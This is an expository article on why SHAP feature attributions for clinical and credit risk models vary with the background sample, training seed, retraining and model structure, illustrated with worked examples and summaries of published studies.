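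Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) with those for uncertain predictions (between 40% and 60%). The explanations for confident predictions were usually steadier, but many still changed between runs. For several models on the borrowers' data, they changed more than the explanations for uncertain predictions did.

A likely reason is that SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If the baseline is 7% and the model confidently predicts 3%, the SHAP values total only minus 4 percentage points, and they may all be small and close together. Any outcome this rare would produce many such cases, including in hospitals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the loan applicant with no stable top three had a predicted risk of 94%, far from any likely baseline. The diabetes data don't help for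 either neural network, because the results for FT-Transformer were missing and the other network made no confident predictions for the 79 women.

On the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, changing the training seed usually altered the explanations more than changing the background sample did, but on the two datasets of about 45,000 people, the background sample mattered more. Small datasets plausibly leave more room for different models, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule about size. If the pattern holds, a hospital with a few hundred patients could enlarge its background sample and still be left with the larger source of variation, the training seed. Refitting the model on new patient data could add further variation.

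### Steadier backgrounds and different questions

K-means clustering is a popular way to get a steadier background. It sorts the training data into, say, 100 clusters and uses one typical record from each, which may not match any real person. Hwang and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced variation between runs.

They also compared the results with an explanation that used all 36,000 training records as the background. For a decision tree on the borrowers' data, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with only 6% of those using 100 random rows. The K-means explanations were consistent across runs, so someone who checked only for repeatability would have preferred the worse approximation. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because the cluster centres are a different reference group and the SHAP values may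 be correct for that group.

The two-feature patient from the first section shows how much the reference group can matter. This patient has high lactate and low blood pressure, and the model predicts a 40% risk of death. Suppose the hospital now compares the patient with a sicker group, such as people in intensive care.

| | General patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 25% |
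| Output given lactate alone | 18% | 30% |
| Output given pressure alone | 14% | 33% |
| Output given both | 40% | 40% |
| SHAP value of lactate | 17 points | 6 points |
| SHAP value of pressure | 13 points | 9 points |

With the sicker group, lactate adds 30 − 25 = 5 points if it enters first and 40 − 33 = 7 if it enters second, for an average of 6. Pressure adds 8 or 10, for an average of 9. Lactate's bar is now the shorter of the two instead of the longer, although the model, the patient and the 40% are unchanged. This calculation uses no random sampling, so repeating it would not reveal the reversal.

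Something similar happens with real data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, used a neural network that predicts death within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less and physical activity contributed much more. The second comparison is probably more useful to his doctor, who can't change his age or sex.

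Some researchers therefore choose the group deliberately. In *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*, each person's background consists of healthy people of nearly the same age.

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present the result as the one true attribution. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour". This is a fair defence of a deliberate choice, but it doesn't cover the variation between two random samples of 100 from the same population, because both samples are used to answer the same question. It also doesn't help a doctor who sees a baseline of 25% on the screen with no indication of whose average it is.

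### Exact algorithms for trees

Many clinical models are ensembles of trees, for which TreeSHAP avoids part of this problem. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact values instead of sampling feature groups, so it always returns the same values for the same background sample.

But a different background sample can give different values. As *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes, the algorithm compares the patient with one reference patient at a time and averages the results:

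$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(b)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of reference patients, and $\phi_i^{(b)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ when patient $b$ is the only one in the reference group. Each term is exact, but the average depends on which patients are in the reference group.

Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, measured this on a bedside monitoring system for cardiac intensive care. Every five minutes, the system uses 86 features to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. When the risk is high enough for an alert, the system uses exact TreeSHAP to select the five most important features for a written summary. Boulanger redrew the background sample ten times at each of five sizes, with each five-minute window of data as one row.

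| Windows in the background sample | Average top-five overlap | Shared features out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.776 | 4.37 |
| 50 | 0.825 | 4.52 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 4.65 |
| 200 | 0.882 | 4.69 |
| 500 | 0.870 | 4.65 |

At 100 windows, the size used in the system, the lists of five features had an average overlap of 0.869 between redraws. Replacing one feature lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/6, so if no pair of lists differed by more than one feature, about 39% of pairs differed and the rest were identical. Boulanger's description of roughly one of the five features changing between redraws is therefore too pessimistic, although this is still a lot of change for an exact algorithm. Boulanger also points out that the written summary names only two features, and that the study did not measure how stable the top two are.

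The system draws its 100 windows with a fixed seed, so in use the same data always give the same explanation. Doctors therefore don't see the chart change between runs, but another seed would have given some patients a different top five, and there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. The explanation also covers only the tree model, while the alert depends on that model and two neural networks.

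Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background sample, so its results don't change between runs. However, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the results depend on how the trees are arranged as well as on what they predict. The two-feature patient from the first section illustrates why, since the output given lactate alone was 18% with independent filling and 30% with conditional filling.

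Two trees that make identical predictions for every patient can give different estimates when pressure is unknown. A tree that splits on lactate first averages over only the high-lactate patients and gives 30%, while one that splits on pressure first averages over all patients and gives 18%. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which two such trees assign opposite signs to the same feature.

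Developers may not know which version they have run. According to the documentation, recent releases of the software use the interventional version if the developer supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise.

### Larger background samples

Because a SHAP value is an average over reference patients, sampling noise should shrink as the sample grows. Ten times as many patients should cut the variance to about a tenth, and the typical error to about a third. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found roughly this pattern for a neural network that predicts death in intensive care. The study redrew the sample of reference patients 100 times at several sizes. Between 100 and 1,000 patients, the variance of the SHAP values fell by 91% for systolic blood pressure and by 87% for lactate. At 1,000 patients, the ranking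 of features across the whole cohort still shifted between samples, mostly in the middle of the list.

Hwang and colleagues saw the same in individual rankings. On the borrowers' data, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, it fell to about zero when they used all 313 training patients, because the background was no longer a random sample. With a small clinical dataset, this kind of noise can therefore be removed with little computation. On the smaller credit dataset, however, the top three for neural networks still differed in about 9 to 13% of pairs with the full training data as background. That dataset has 16 features, which form 65,536 groups, and the software tried at most 1,024 of them.

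Boulanger's results seem to contradict this, since the overlap hardly improved beyond 100 windows. But the SHAP values varied more, relative to their size, with 500 windows than with 100. Random sampling should not produce this pattern, and Boulanger acknowledges that ten redraws are too few to resolve it. The plateau in overlap is therefore weak evidence that 100 windows are enough, even for this system.

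The main objection to larger background samples is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of rows. One of Hwang and colleagues' runs on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor with 100 background rows, or nearly ten seconds per borrower. With 1,600 rows, each borrower would take about two and a half minutes. A clinic could wait that long for one patient, but it would be too slow for a monitor that updates every five minutes for a whole ward. Explanations of tree models are far quicker to compute. Boulanger's took a median of 2.55 milliseconds each, so a larger background would be practical there.

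A larger sample only brings the result closer to the value for the population it was drawn from. If the hospital samples a million general patients when the doctor wants a comparison with intensive care patients, the chart will be very stable but will still show a comparison with the wrong group.

### Reporting several runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results over several runs instead of a single explanation. Their report on the loan applicant is an example. The SHAP values here are in percentage points.

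| Feature | Median value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Amount of loan | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

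The paper defines a "stable core" as the features that rank in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no such features, while the typical applicant in the same dataset has three, so the opening example is close to the worst case. A report like this would be most useful for distinguishing applicants who have a stable core from those who don't, which a single chart can't do.

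The researchers say the four-out-of-five rule is only an illustration, and five runs is a small sample. A feature with a 70% chance of reaching the top three in any one run would qualify for the core about 53% of the time, so a second set of five runs might well give a different core.

Another, simpler use of the extra runs is to average them. If the software tries every feature group, averaging five runs, each with a different set of 100 reference patients, gives exactly the same SHAP values as one run with all 500. The average is more than twice as precise as any single run, so the chart should show the average, and the spread between the five runs can indicate how much noise remains. Showing five separate charts would make the explanation look less certain than the available data allow.

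Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem with K-means or the reversal caused by the sicker reference group, because those explanations barely change from run to run. A report would also need to name the reference group and, ideally, compare the explanation with one from a second plausible group.

It is unclear whether doctors would use this information. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to present such variation to non-experts. Most clinicians in the St. Louis focus groups did not even want confidence intervals, and this table gives both a range of values and a range of ranks for every feature. A hospital might do better to run the checks in the background and avoid ranking features whose order is not consistent across runs.

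## One patient, many retrained models

Even if a hospital removed all the variation between SHAP runs, a patient's predicted risk and SHAP chart would still depend on which patients the developers happened to train the model on.

### Refitting the model on resampled patients

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2022) explains how developers can use their existing data to estimate how much predicted risks would vary between retrained models. They draw patients at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new "bootstrap" sample is as large as the original. Some patients therefore appear several times and others not at all. The developers then repeat every step of building the model on this sample, including any tuning or feature selection, and use the new model to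 predict each original patient's risk. After at least 200 rounds, they can compare each patient's original prediction with those from the retrained models.

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability and illustrate them with simulated patients, about half of whom have the outcome. They built 1,000 models, each from a fresh sample of 100 patients, and applied every model to the same population.

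| Level | What should stay the same | Estimates from the 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average risk in the population | 42% to 58% for 95% of models |
| 2 | Distribution of risks in the population | Noticeably different in two example models |
| 3 | Average risk in a subgroup | Mostly 10% to 30% |
| 4 | One person's risk | 14% to 85% |

The person in the last row had a true risk of about 50%. With 5,000 patients per sample, the estimates for such a person stayed within about 10 percentage points of the true risk. Riley and Collins's own criteria require at least 385 patients for this problem. With 385 patients, predictions were stable at the first two levels but still varied widely for individuals.

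The same thing happens with real patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting risk, with eight features. With the full dataset, the bootstrap models gave a patient with a predicted risk of 20% risks between 15% and 25%. With only 500 patients, they gave a patient with the same predicted risk anywhere from roughly 0 to 80%.

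A developer who checked only AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, would have missed this. The model built on 500 patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model built on all the patients, and 95% of its bootstrap versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82. AUC summarises performance across all patients, so it can stay about the same while the predicted risks for individual patients change a lot.

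Tree ensembles can be even less stable. Riley and Collins trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 752 of the GUSTO-I patients. When Riley and Collins refitted the model, patients with an original predicted risk of 10% got new predictions ranging from 0 to 50%.

### Changing only the random seed

Bootstrapping changes the training data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) also trained each model 100 times on the same patients, with the same design and settings, changing only the random seed. In a neural network, the seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the training algorithm processes the patients.

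The study used two measures. The empirical prediction interval width is the range of a patient's 100 predicted risks after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5%. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of model pairs that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 90 models recommend treatment and 10 don't, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 18%. The rate peaks at just over 50%, when the models are evenly split.

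The table gives the average interval width, in percentage points, for simulated patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | Training patients | New patients each time | Same patients, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 500 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, randomised training | 500 | 24.0 | 8.3 |
| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 |
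| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, randomised training | 5,000 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

With 500 training patients, the network's accuracy was 73.3% and hardly changed from seed to seed, but these patients' predicted risks typically varied over a range of nearly 14 points. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect in neural networks as comparable to that of new training data. This overstates the seed's effect for the smaller sample, where it was little more than a quarter as large, but is closer for the larger sample, where it was 60% as large. The training algorithm matters as well as the type of model. Logistic regression gave identical predictions every time with a deterministic algorithm, but not with a randomised one.

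Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on GUSTO-I, training on 500 or 5,000 patients and testing on 10,000 others. Logistic regression and the neural network were both about 92 to 93% accurate. (Only 7% of patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would also be 93% accurate.) The network's predictions for individuals still varied markedly more than the regression's. They varied most for high-risk patients, who were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so the treatment decision often stayed the same. But when a patient's predicted risk moves between 30% and 50%, the SHAP chart has to change too, even if the doctor would treat them either way.

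### The same risk with different contributions

If retraining the model changes a patient's prediction but not the baseline, some of the patient's SHAP values must change too. They can also change when the prediction stays the same.

A linear model might predict risk from systolic and diastolic blood pressure, the upper and lower numbers of a reading, which tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a patient is one unit above average on both. One refit gives each pressure a weight of 3 percentage points per unit, while another gives systolic pressure 8 and diastolic pressure −2. Both refits add 6 points to this patient's risk. With independent filling, a SHAP value in a linear model is the weight multiplied by the distance from the average, so one chart shows two bars of +3 and the other shows +8 and −2. Modellers can tell from the data which split is better only if it includes enough patients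 whose two pressures diverge.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* describes this problem in a logistic regression for 1,961 people, with several overlapping measures of body size. Developers often add a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero. Here, changing the penalty's strength by several orders of magnitude barely affected performance but changed how the model divided credit among correlated features. The researchers explained the most strongly penalised model whose performance was within one standard error of the best. This is a sensible rule, but another could have produced a different chart.

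*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows how much can depend on that choice. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. But HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 splits when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak.

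Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found large differences between models' SHAP explanations, even with only six features. They trained neural networks on bootstrap samples from the Framingham Heart Study to predict coronary heart disease from sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. The two blood pressures ranked highest in SHAP importance in one network and lowest in some others. Correlation between them may be part of the reason, though the paper does not test this.

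These are cohort rankings, not charts for one patient. They also come from the extremes of a large set of networks, so we can infer little from them about how much two typical networks differ. Still, a cohort ranking could hardly change this much unless many patients' charts changed too.

A cancer study gives a better idea of typical agreement. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) predicted survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. For each of 15 cancer types, they trained 50 neural networks on different splits of the patients and listed each network's top 100 genes according to DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. They scored the overlap between lists with the Kuncheva index, which is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical lists. For lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, the median score was just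 above 0.41. Two random lists would share five genes on average, so a score of 0.41 means about 44 shared genes out of 100.

DeepSHAP was the most stable of the six methods overall, and the least stable had a median of about 0.02, or seven shared genes. But the 50 networks were trained on overlapping groups of patients, so networks trained at separate hospitals would probably agree less. Zuo and colleagues also found that more stable lists contained more genes associated with survival, and they propose stability as a proxy for biological validity. Stability is at best a rough proxy, since a network can rely on the same misleading gene each time it is retrained.

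### Five refits for one patient

In this invented example, a hospital refits its model five times. Each version has a baseline of 10% and predicts a 24% risk for the same patient. The SHAP values are in percentage points.

| Refit | Lactate | All other features | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24% |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 24% |
| 4 | −1 | 15 | 24% |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 24% |

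Lactate's contribution averages 6 points across the five refits, with a standard deviation of about 5.9. It accounts for the whole rise above the baseline in the third refit and slightly lowers the risk in the fourth, the only one where its sign changes. A doctor sees the chart from only one refit, and nothing on it shows that the others differ.

Riley and Collins's check would not detect the problem either, because the predicted risk does not change. Developers would have to save each patient's predictions and SHAP values from every refit. Some papers do part of this. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrained its model on 100 bootstrap samples, but recorded only the ten features with the largest average SHAP values across the cohort. Lactate could appear in that list for all 100 samples even if its contribution for this patient varied between −1 and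 14.

### Larger samples and averaged models

More data is the most dependable remedy for unstable predictions. In GUSTO-I, increasing the sample from 500 patients to 40,830 narrowed the range of predictions for a patient at 20% from about 80 points to 10. But few hospitals have that many patients with the condition they want to predict, and more data was less effective at reducing the variation caused by seeds. In Miller and Blume's simulation, ten times as many patients reduced that variation only from 13.7 to 9.3 points for the two-layer network, and it rose slightly for the logistic regression with randomised training. Even a large sample may contain few patients in whom two correlated features diverge, so the predictions may stabilise at a much smaller sample size than the split of SHAP credit between those features.

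Another option is to train many models and average their predictions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that, on average, this doubled the agreement between feature attributions on key metrics. It also proposes that the ensemble make no prediction when its models disagree too much. With ten models, this usually happened in 1 to 5% of cases. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also reports promising results from averaging but describes the problem as unsolved. Riley and colleagues say that ensembles can still be unstable, as the random forest above was.

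Matijevic and Yau object that an ensemble is harder to interpret because its members use the features differently. I think this objection is weaker than it looks. When an ensemble averages its members' outputs and the members share a reference group, the additivity axiom implies that its SHAP values are exactly the averages of theirs. If the hospital installed the average of the five refits, lactate would contribute 6 points, and a chart showing 6 would be faithful to the installed program. The chart wouldn't show how much the members disagree, but the hospital could report that separately.

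An averaged explanation is more misleading when the hospital uses only one of the models. Bensmail reconstructed a published search for biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest single refit had only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene appeared in all 20 refits. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* averages each patient's SHAP values over ten models that had not trained on that patient. This is a good way to avoid explaining a model on its own training data, but the average may not match the explanation from any of the ten.

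Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, trained up to 400 random forests for each person, each with a new seed. They combined the forests' feature rankings, which came from the built-in importance measure instead of SHAP, partly because SHAP took longer to compute. The combined rankings stopped changing at about 400 runs, but an average over that many runs would be expected to settle even if the individual forests disagreed. The method also keeps only the runs that predicted the person's outcome correctly. A clinic can't do this for a new patient, whose outcome is still unknown, and the filtering discards the explanations of wrong predictions, which doctors most need to recognise.

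### Training a model to be stable

Matijevic and Yau's own remedy produces a single model. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples, then train a final network on the original data while penalising it for departing from the predictions of the others:

quantity to minimise = misfit to the data + λ × average gap from the bootstrap predictions

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two predicted risks, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty brought predictions closer to the median prediction of the bootstrap networks. The average distance fell from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points in GUSTO-I, from 8.8 to 5.7 in Framingham, and from 9.2 to 7.1 in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. AUC stayed about the same.

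The training partly ensures these results, because it pushes the network towards the same predictions the researchers then use to judge it. A more convincing test would repeat the whole procedure on a new sample of patients and compare the two penalised networks.

The evidence on explanations is weaker still. Matijevic and Yau report that SHAP values from the penalised and ordinary networks had correlations of 0.86 in GUSTO-I, 0.92 in Framingham and 0.53 in SUPPORT (the abstract gives slightly higher figures for the first two). So the penalty didn't change the explanations much in two of the datasets. But this similarity has little value if the ordinary network's explanation was an accident of its training data. The penalty also applies only to predictions, so it would treat the five refits above, which all predict 24%, as agreeing perfectly.

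### Intervals on contributions

Developers can also leave the variation in place and report it, as Yang and Liu recommend. For the invented patient, the chart could give lactate a range of −1 to 14 points. Five refits are too few for a reliable range, but with the 200 that Riley and Collins suggest, developers could show the middle 95% of values. Riley and Collins avoid calling such ranges for predicted risks "confidence intervals", because the term would imply that the patient's true risk probably lies inside. The same caution applies to SHAP values, for which it is even less clear what the true value would be.

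*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a range for each SHAP value in a decision tree without refitting the tree. The prediction at each endpoint of a tree, or leaf, is the share of its training patients who had the disease. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf had it, the prediction is 33.3%. One more patient would change that to 32.8% (20/61) or 34.4% (21/61), depending on whether that patient had the disease. For a given patient, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, and the weights stay the same as long as the tree's branches do. The method adds a few imaginary patients wherever they would change the SHAP value most, and reports the lowest and highest results.

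Zhu and colleagues apply this to a tree that predicts diabetes, using two imaginary patients. For a 21-year-old whom the tree classifies as non-diabetic, glucose lowers the prediction by 13.7 points (range 13.3 to 14.1), body mass index by 13.0 (12.2 to 13.5) and age by 5.9 (5.3 to 7.3). The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of age. A chart that put the two in joint first place would be easy to read and would avoid a ranking that the data don't support. For a 51-year-old with high glucose whom the tree classifies as diabetic, glucose adds 35.7 points (33.4 to 36.5), more than three times as much as any other feature.

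However, the range for the younger patient's glucose is less than one point wide, which is probably far too narrow. The method keeps the tree's branches fixed, while retraining could choose different features and thresholds. Zhu and colleagues compared their intervals with the variation over 100 bootstrap refits and found average rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. A rank correlation measures only how well the method ranks a patient's features by how much their contributions vary, so intervals a tenth of the correct width would give the same correlation. For forests, the method looks like a quick way to flag unstable contributions, but developers would still need to refit the model to find out how unstable they are.

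### If the installed model never changes

One could object that differences between retrained models don't matter, because a hospital installs only one. If it installed the third refit, then 14 points for lactate is a correct account of what that model computed, and nobody uses the other four refits. Hwang and colleagues likewise note that explanations may differ between retrained models because the models behave differently, not because SHAP is noisy.

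This is a good objection, and Riley and Collins go too far when they call attempts to explain an unstable model "futile". If the laboratory contaminated the lactate sample, the doctor needs to know that the installed program relied on the result, even though the fourth refit would have ignored it.

But a doctor may also take the chart to mean that lactate is the main sign of danger in this patient. The other refits are relevant to that conclusion, because the developers had no better reason to install the third than the fourth. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who want to change a model's decision. A tree-based model and a linear one can give someone the same classification but imply different ways for that person to get another result.

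When the hospital retrains its installed model on newer records, the patient's predicted risk could stay at 24% while lactate's bar shrinks from 14 points to 2, and a doctor might think the patient's condition had changed. The hospital could make this mistake less likely by showing the installed model's SHAP value for lactate together with the range from the refits.

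## A 43-year-old heart patient: what one SHAP value does not imply

Even if a hospital never retrains its model and always uses the same background sample, so that a patient's SHAP chart never changes, a doctor can draw false conclusions from the chart. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a hypothetical doctor who uses a model to predict chronic heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for the patient's age is −0.22. The doctor wants to understand the model well enough to decide whether to trust its prediction, not to find out what causes heart disease.

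Günther and colleagues think a doctor might naturally conclude that:

- similar patients have similar SHAP values for age
- this patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older
- predicted risk rises with age in general

The two conclusions about being older come from a dependence plot, which has a dot for each patient, with age along the bottom and the SHAP value for age up the side. In the example, a 53-year-old has a SHAP value of zero for age. This is higher than the 43-year-old's −0.22, so ten more years would seem to raise the risk.

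The model produces a score instead of a percentage, and classifies patients with a positive score as sick. Scores like this are usually log-odds. If so, the SHAP value of −0.22 for age corresponds to multiplying the patient's predicted odds of disease by about 0.80. This value compares the patient with the reference group as a whole, not with the same patient at another age.

Günther and colleagues trained three tree ensembles on a public heart disease dataset. Each of the doctor's conclusions was wrong for at least one patient, although the software had computed the SHAP values correctly.

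### Similar patients with opposite signs

For one of the models, a boosted ensemble of 100 small trees, most patients around 43 had SHAP values for age between about −0.3 and −0.1. A doctor who expected similar patients to have similar values would have been roughly right.

The same expectation was wrong for a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit. Günther and colleagues plotted one patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. Even among neighbours of almost exactly the same age, some had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones. Whether the doctor thought age raised or lowered the prediction would have depended on which of these patients came in.

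The property missing here is local stability. SHAP values are locally stable around a patient $x_0$ if, for every feature $j$ and every patient $x$ in some surrounding region,

$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j$$

where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. It means little to call an explanation "stable" without giving the region and the tolerances, since almost any explanation is stable if the region is small enough or the tolerances are large enough.

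SHAP values can be locally stable only if the model is, because they add up to its prediction. If the SHAP values for a model's three features stay within tolerances of 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, its predictions can't differ from the patient's by more than 4 points anywhere in the region. If a neighbour's prediction is 10 points higher, at least one SHAP value must have changed by more than its tolerance. SHAP values can still be unstable when the model is stable, because two of them can change a lot in opposite directions and leave the prediction unchanged.

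A preprint posted in August 2026 reports more reassuring results, based on genetic data from 1,100 patients with various cancers. The test measured how much the explanations changed when random noise was added to the data or features were removed. The lists of selected features had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.778, which for lists of ten would mean almost nine shared features. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.858, where 1 means an identical order. The preprint also proposes a "Global Stability Index" of 0.770 as a benchmark for explanations in oncology.

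These are good scores, but they don't measure what the doctor wants to know. An aggregate can be high while some patients' explanations are very unstable. Feature rankings also usually ignore the sign of SHAP values, so two neighbours with values of −0.22 and +0.22 for age could have identical rankings. A benchmark should also come from more than one dataset. The preprint presents the repeated appearance of one gene, SPRR1B, as confirmation that the model had found a robust biological signal, but consistency alone can't show that.

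### A rising plot and a falling prediction

Even when SHAP values look stable, a dependence plot can show the wrong direction of effect for a single patient. Günther and colleagues found one such case with the boosted model. Among the patient's neighbours, the SHAP value for age rose with age. But when the researchers varied this patient's age and kept the other features fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

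The plot shows the SHAP value of one feature, but the prediction depends on all of them. A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features if the model contains interactions between features. The researchers suspected that this happened with exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion). Its SHAP value ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among neighbours who had it, so it must also have depended on something else, possibly age.

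An invented model with two features shows how the reversal works. For people without angina, it predicts a 10% risk at age 43 and 30% at age 53. For people with angina, it predicts 40% at 43 and 30% at 53. Half the reference patients are 43 and half are 53, and 20% of each age group have angina. The table shows one patient with angina, with SHAP values in percentage points.

| | At 43 | At 53 |
|---|---|---|
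| Baseline | 23% | 23% |
| SHAP value of age | −1 | +1 |
| SHAP value of angina | +18 | +6 |
| Predicted risk | 40% | 30% |

Ten more years of age lower this patient's prediction from 40% to 30%, yet age's SHAP value rises by 2 points. This is because SHAP averages the effect of age when angina is known with its effect when angina is unknown. When angina is known, the extra years lower the prediction by 10 points. When it is unknown, SHAP uses an average prediction over people who mostly don't have angina, and the extra years raise that average from 16% to 30%. The average of −10 and +14 is +2. The drop in the prediction shows up in angina's SHAP value, which falls by 12 points.

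In this model, risk rises with age only for the 80% of people without angina, so we also can't conclude that risk rises with age in general. The patient's SHAP value for age at 43 is only −1, but this does not imply that age barely matters to the prediction.

Changing age alone also doesn't forecast how the patient will age. Ten years later, their blood pressure and maximum heart rate would probably be different too, and the model would use the new readings.

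### When the plot can be trusted

An additive model rules out this reversal, because it adds up a separate function for each feature:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

With the independent filling that Günther and colleagues use, the SHAP value for age is then the model's function for age minus its average, so everyone of the same age gets the same value. The dots in the dependence plot lie on a single line, which shows exactly how any patient's prediction changes with age.

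Günther and colleagues showed this with their remaining model, an ensemble of 300 trees that each split once. Each tree therefore uses only one feature, so the sum of the trees can't contain interactions. The boosted model's trees could make three splits in a row, which is enough for one tree to combine age with angina.

The paper slightly overstates its case when it says the conclusions about age hold *only* if the model is additive. In a model where age raises everyone's risk but raises smokers' risk more, age and smoking interact, yet risk still rises with age. Without additivity, the conclusions may still be true, but the plot isn't enough to establish them. Even with an additive model, a single value of −0.22 doesn't show whether the line is rising or falling at 43, so the doctor needs the whole plot. Additivity doesn't guarantee local stability either, because the line can jump between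 43 and 44.

Few flexible models are additive everywhere, but a doctor may only need the model to be roughly additive for patients like this one. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values can show whether it is. The test uses the variance of each feature's SHAP value among patients with the same value of that feature, such as the variance of the SHAP value for age among patients of the same age. If this variance averages at most $\varepsilon$ for every feature within a region of similar patients, then some additive model matches the real one there with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features.

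This guarantee can be weak. If the SHAP values of ten features each typically vary by 1 percentage point, the additive model could be off by 10 points in the worst case. The researchers suggest measuring the actual error before relying on the plot.

### Why SHAP values can't settle the question alone

If the model is sufficiently flexible, the doctor can't replace these checks by studying the SHAP values more carefully. Two such models can give this patient exactly the same prediction and SHAP values but make different predictions for other patients. The SHAP values therefore do little to narrow down how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat this patient at another age.

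Günther and colleagues formalised this idea in 2025. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP values are not informative in this sense unless we assume something about the model, such as that it is simple. Adding a guarantee of local stability makes them informative if the tolerances are small enough.

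The theorem's requirement that the tolerances be "small enough" is loose. For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%, they need only add up to less than 60 percentage points. If they added up to 59, the guarantee would rule out only predictions above 99% for similar patients. A guarantee counts as informative here if it rules out any predictions at all, but doctors would want far tighter tolerances.

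Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related but more specific result about whether someone who sees only a feature's SHAP value can work out how the model's output responds to that feature near this patient. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model has no interactions, each feature must get the contribution it would get by itself.

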